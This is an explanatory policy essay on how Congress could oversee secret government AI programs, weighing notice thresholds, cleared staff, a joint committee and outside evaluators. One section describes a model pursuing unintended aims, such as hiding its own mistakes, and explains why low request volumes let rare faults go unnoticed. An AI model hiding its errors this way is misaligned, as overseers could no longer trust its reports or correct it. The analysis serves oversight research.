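The officials may also misunderstand their own system. In *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her book, Deeks recalls that the office of the director of national intelligence once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. That error did not involve AI, but the staff of a national commission on AI later interviewed officials who freely admitted they did not understand the technology's basic concepts.

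| What the senator wants to know | What she could check |
|---|---|
| Is the program lawful and properly funded? | The legal opinion, the budget and the contract, if officials provide them |
| Who approved it, and for which tasks? | Signed approvals and written limits on use |
| How often is it wrong? | Test results, but she needs an expert to judge whether the tests were realistic |
| What data did the contractor train it on? | Very little, since government lawyers may not be able to trace it themselves |
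| Why did it choose the hospital's network? | Probably nothing conclusive |

Legislators may also be unaware of failures they should be asking about. Deeks warns that they may not know whether an important intelligence report was produced with AI or how much autonomy a weapon had, as Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book.

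Legislators could judge an AI model's accuracy even if nobody can fully explain how it works, just as a supervisor can track how often a human analyst's hunches are right. An agency could run its model on 10,000 past cases with known answers, and a senator could understand the error rate. But somebody independent has to choose the cases, and secrecy makes it hard to bring that person in.

### Fewer people watching

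A more worrying failure is misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues something its operators did not intend, for example by hiding its own mistakes. No secret frontier AI laboratory is publicly known, so the evidence on whether a small group would notice such behavior comes from other secret programs and from how companies work now.

A closed project has some advantages. Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies' internal controls are so weak that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. A project that recorded everything its staff and models did might catch strange behavior sooner. With no rival about to release a product, managers could also stop to investigate, and an isolated network would limit the damage in the meantime.

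The managers of two secret programs, the A-12 and Timber Wind, relied on hopeful forecasts that few people were in a position to challenge. Deeks argues that secrecy encourages groupthink and helps officials conceal mistakes.

Rare faults are also harder to find when a system handles fewer requests. If a model misbehaves once in a million requests, a public service handling 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 examples daily. A secret system handling 100,000 a day will produce one every ten days, and the analyst who sees it may take it for an ordinary error. A closed project would probably notice some dramatic failures sooner than a public one, especially inside its own laboratory. It would probably notice subtle failures later, and Congress would learn of both kinds later.

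### When officials would have to tell Congress

The main proposals differ in what would set them off and who would learn about the program.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who would learn of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Notice above a threshold | A project passes a set amount of compute or spending | The committees that oversee the agency |
| Deeks's "AI Determination" | The president approves a high-risk AI tool | Committees named in the law |
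| Cleared technical staff | None, since they work all year | The committees that employ them |
| Joint Committee on AI | None, if the law gives it continuous access | Its members and permanent staff |
| Ban on waived status | The Pentagon puts frontier AI in a special access program | All members of the defense committees |
| Cleared outside evaluators | A new model or a serious failure | The agency, and Congress if the law requires it |

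A threshold is simple to apply because officials can count chips and dollars without deciding whether a project is dangerous, but the number is hard to choose. By the estimates given earlier, a threshold of $100 million a year would cover a new laboratory and the most expensive efforts to adapt a company's model, but not a model that thousands of analysts use every day, which might cost $75 million or less. Agencies could also stay under a spending threshold by dividing a project among several contracts or accepting donated compute, which costs them nothing. A compute threshold could cover donations by counting chips regardless of who paid for them, but Congress would have to keep lowering it as chips and algorithms improved.

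*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) proposes a law covering AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or that could seriously damage foreign or military relations if exposed. Examples include AI that can start an armed conflict on its own and AI that leads directly to decisions to detain people. Before an agency used such a tool, the president would sign a determination that it was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The president would notify certain committees soon afterward and keep them informed of significant failures.

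Deeks's proposed law would cover a cheap but dangerous system that a spending rule would miss. It would not cover a laboratory that was still training its model, because nobody would have used the tool yet. It also lets the president decide what counts as high-risk. The proposal is modeled on the covert action statute, and if Congress copied that statute's exceptions too, the president could sometimes tell only the Gang of Eight.

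Patel argues that notice works well for a single event, such as a raid, but battlefield software may run day and night. Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents require notice. Annual lists could help with such systems. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to list national security AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, and Patel suggests that Congress require unclassified summaries of the lists.

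According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks has argued that people agree on procedures more easily than on the substance of rules. But Patel notes that both parties see AI as a way to beat China, which gives legislators little reason to want even a procedure that might slow AI down.

### Experts inside Congress

Committees notified of a secret AI project need someone who can understand the notice. Staff engineers with security clearances could read test results, question contractors and tell a member when an official's answer made no sense. Senator Rockefeller had no such help when officials briefed him on Stellar Wind.

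The executive could still undermine this arrangement by delaying an engineer's clearance or by waiving a program's reporting requirements, which would shut out most committee staff. To prevent this, Congress would need to guarantee a named technical aide access even to waived programs. It would also have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more.

Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a subcommittee on national security and a permanent staff that could serve as an in-house think tank. A few legislators could then build up knowledge over years instead of starting over with each briefing. Congress created a similar joint committee for nuclear energy in 1946 but abolished it in 1977, after critics complained that it had become a promoter of the industry.

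A new committee would also have to take access and authority from existing ones, whose leaders have already lobbied against a House select committee on AI. If it could not write spending bills, it might know the most about a program but have little power to stop it.

### Ending waivers and bringing in outsiders

Congress could forbid the defense secretary to waive reports on frontier AI programs. Every member of the defense committees could then have access to the reports, instead of at most a dozen leaders. Officials would object that more people would know the secret, but the law could let them withhold model weights and attack methods while requiring them to report each program's existence, cost, legal basis and failures.

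The ban's effect would depend on which models it covered. If it covered only models that the Pentagon trained itself, officials could waive reports on a company's model that they had adapted. If it covered every use of a frontier model, the committees could receive hundreds of reports about AI office assistants. The ban would also leave the intelligence agencies' rules unchanged, so officials might move a sensitive project to one of those agencies.

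Deeks also suggests an independent board of experts, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which sits inside the executive branch and has access to classified information. Patel agrees that such review is critical but says the existing board would need a much broader mission and more money to do it. Davidson and colleagues want audits to check for secret loyalties, which would not appear in a budget report.

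Evaluators with security clearances could test a model in the agency's secure rooms without taking a copy away. They could still be misled if the agency gave them an older version or barred them from testing the uses that mattered most. Many qualified people work for the companies whose models they would be judging. The president might dismiss evaluators who reported bad news, as Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in 2025. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring evaluators to send their findings to the committees and the agency on the same day.
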